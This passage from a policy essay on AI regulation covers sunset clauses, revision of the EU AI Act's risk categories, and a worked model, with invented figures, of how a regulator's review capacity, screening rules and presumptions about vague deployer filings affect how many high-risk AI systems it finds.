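An end date can also apply to a permissive default. Thierer's model for AI is the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. According to *AI laws could stifle innovation, but broad preemption would be ‘reckless’*, the act stopped American states from introducing new taxes on internet access or online sales for three years. Congress then extended the ban several times and made the ban on taxing internet access permanent in 2016. The EU has also kept extending its deadlines for older medical devices. An end date forces a decision, but it doesn't ensure that anyone has gathered new evidence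 by then.

The EU AI Act lets the Commission revise its risk categories. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann recommends refining the Act's risk framework over time through delegated acts, which let the Commission amend parts of a law without passing a new one. This can correct a badly drawn category, but it does not set a deadline for reviewing an individual system.

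A provisional status also needs a rule for what happens if it expires before anyone has reviewed the system. If the system is then classed as ordinary, its deployer gains by stalling. If it is classed as high-risk, firms with harmless systems face strict duties because of the regulator's backlog, and the regulator has little reason to hurry. A fairer rule would depend on who caused the delay. A deployer that had withheld evidence would move to the strict class, while one that had supplied everything would drop the expensive duties and keep cheap ones such as logging.

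Defenders of precaution could object that this rule would release some dangerous systems only because an office was short of staff, and defenders of a light default could reply that the alternative would punish firms for the same shortage. How much either objection matters depends on the size of the backlog.

### The 1,000 systems with 300 reviews a year

Suppose the office responsible for the 1,000 systems in the first section can complete 300 full reviews a year. All the inputs here are invented. A full review is assumed always to recognise a high-risk system, which is optimistic given how many rare cancers radiologists miss. When the office has more flagged files than it can review, it chooses at random. The last column shows the same policies with 150 reviews a year.

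| Policy | Files flagged | High-risk systems among them | Found with 300 reviews | Found with 150 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every system presumed high-risk, no screen | 1,000 | 50 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Original screen | 235 | 45 | 45 | 29 |
| More sensitive screen | 333 | 47.5 | 43 | 21 |
| Original screen, with 25 high-risk deployers vague | 225 | 35 | 35 | 23 |
| The same, with every vague file flagged | 318 | 47.5 | 45 | 22 |
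| The same, after 60 harmless deployers document their purpose | 270 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 26 |

The most cautious rule in the table presumes that every system is high-risk and requires a full review of each, and it produces the worst result. A regulator using it finds 15 of the 50 high-risk systems in the first year, because the presumption gives reviewers no basis for choosing which systems to review first.

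The more sensitive screen catches 95% of the high-risk systems instead of 90%, but it flags 30% of the low-risk ones instead of 20%. On average, it flags 47.5 high-risk systems and 285 low-risk ones. The office can review only 90% of the flagged systems, so it finds about 43 high-risk ones, two fewer than with the original screen.

The sensitive screen causes this loss only because the office gives faint and clear warnings the same priority. The office could avoid the loss by reviewing the files with clearer warnings first. If the larger pile contains every file the original screen would have flagged, reviewers can start with those 235 and find 45 high-risk systems, then use the remaining 65 reviews on the extra files and find one or two more.

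### When deployers are vague

Now suppose that 25 of the 50 deployers with high-risk systems describe them vaguely, and that the original screen catches only half of these systems. It still catches 90% of the other 25, so the vague descriptions reduce the number of high-risk systems the office finds from 45 to 35.

Another 100 deployers submit vague files although their systems are harmless. A vague file therefore has a 20% chance of being high-risk, compared with about 3% for a clear one. If the regulator presumes that systems with vague files are high-risk, it flags all 125 and keeps screening the rest. The office then has about 318 flags, slightly more than it can review, but it still finds about 45 high-risk systems.

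Like the penalty defaults described earlier, the presumption gives harmless deployers a reason to document their purpose. If 60 of the 100 do so, they go through the ordinary screen, which flags only 12 of them. The number of flagged files then falls to about 270, so the office can review every one and find all 47.5 high-risk systems.

Some high-risk deployers may respond by filing false documents. If ten do and the screen catches half of them, the office finds 42.5 high-risk deployers. Even if all 25 do, it finds 35, the same number as when it ignored vagueness.

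Thierer could still fairly complain that 40 harmless deployers stay under suspicion because they did not explain their systems. Small firms that depend on a vendor for the information would be helped more by a standard form that vendors must complete than by a longer deadline.

### Which inputs matter

The number of reviews matters most. The last policy in the table finds 47.5 high-risk systems with 300 reviews and 26 with 150. With 300 reviews, it would find 32 if the screen's false-alarm rate for clearly described systems doubled from 20% to 40%, and 36 if the share of clearly described high-risk systems that the screen catches fell by half, from 90% to 45%.

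Whether the presumption is worth having can also depend on the number of reviews. Below about 234 reviews a year, flagging every vague file finds slightly fewer high-risk systems than ignoring vagueness, unless some harmless deployers respond by documenting their purpose. With 300 reviews and no such response, the presumption does worse once more than about 210 harmless deployers are vague. If 60% of them document their purpose, that threshold rises to about 530.

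Duties that apply without a review change the comparison. Suppose every flagged system must immediately keep logs and have a person check its decisions, and that this prevents half of the harm from a high-risk system until a reviewer reaches it. The more sensitive screen still leaves between four and five high-risk systems waiting, but the duties prevent half of their harm. The result is equivalent to finding about 45 systems, roughly the same as with the original screen, even if the office chooses files at random. However, another 95 harmless systems must meet the duties.

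The regulator could go further and impose these duties on all 1,000 systems, while still using the original screen to choose which to review. If all deployers describe their systems clearly, the screen misses five high-risk systems, and the duties would halve the harm from them. At 20 units of harm per miss, that prevents 50 units, but 760 more harmless systems would be subject to the duties. The policy is worthwhile only if the burden on each of them is less than about 0.07 units. In the earlier example, a month in the strict status was a burden of one unit, so this limit equals about two days in that status. If 25 high-risk deployers are vague, the screen misses 15 systems, and the limit rises to about six days. Automatic logging might stay under that limit, but having a person check every decision probably wouldn't.

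An automatic end date also becomes more dangerous as the backlog grows. Suppose a provisional status lapses after a year for any system the office has not reviewed. Under the more sensitive screen, 300 reviews would leave about 33 flagged systems unreviewed, including four or five high-risk ones. With 150 reviews, the status would lapse for about 183 systems, including 26 high-risk ones, more than half of the high-risk total.

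Scheduled re-assessment takes up some of the same capacity. If the office reopens 235 cases after a year and each takes five working days, compared with 30 for a full review, they use as much time as 39 full reviews. An office with capacity for 300 full reviews could manage that and still review 235 newly flagged systems, but one with capacity for 250 would fall behind in the second year.
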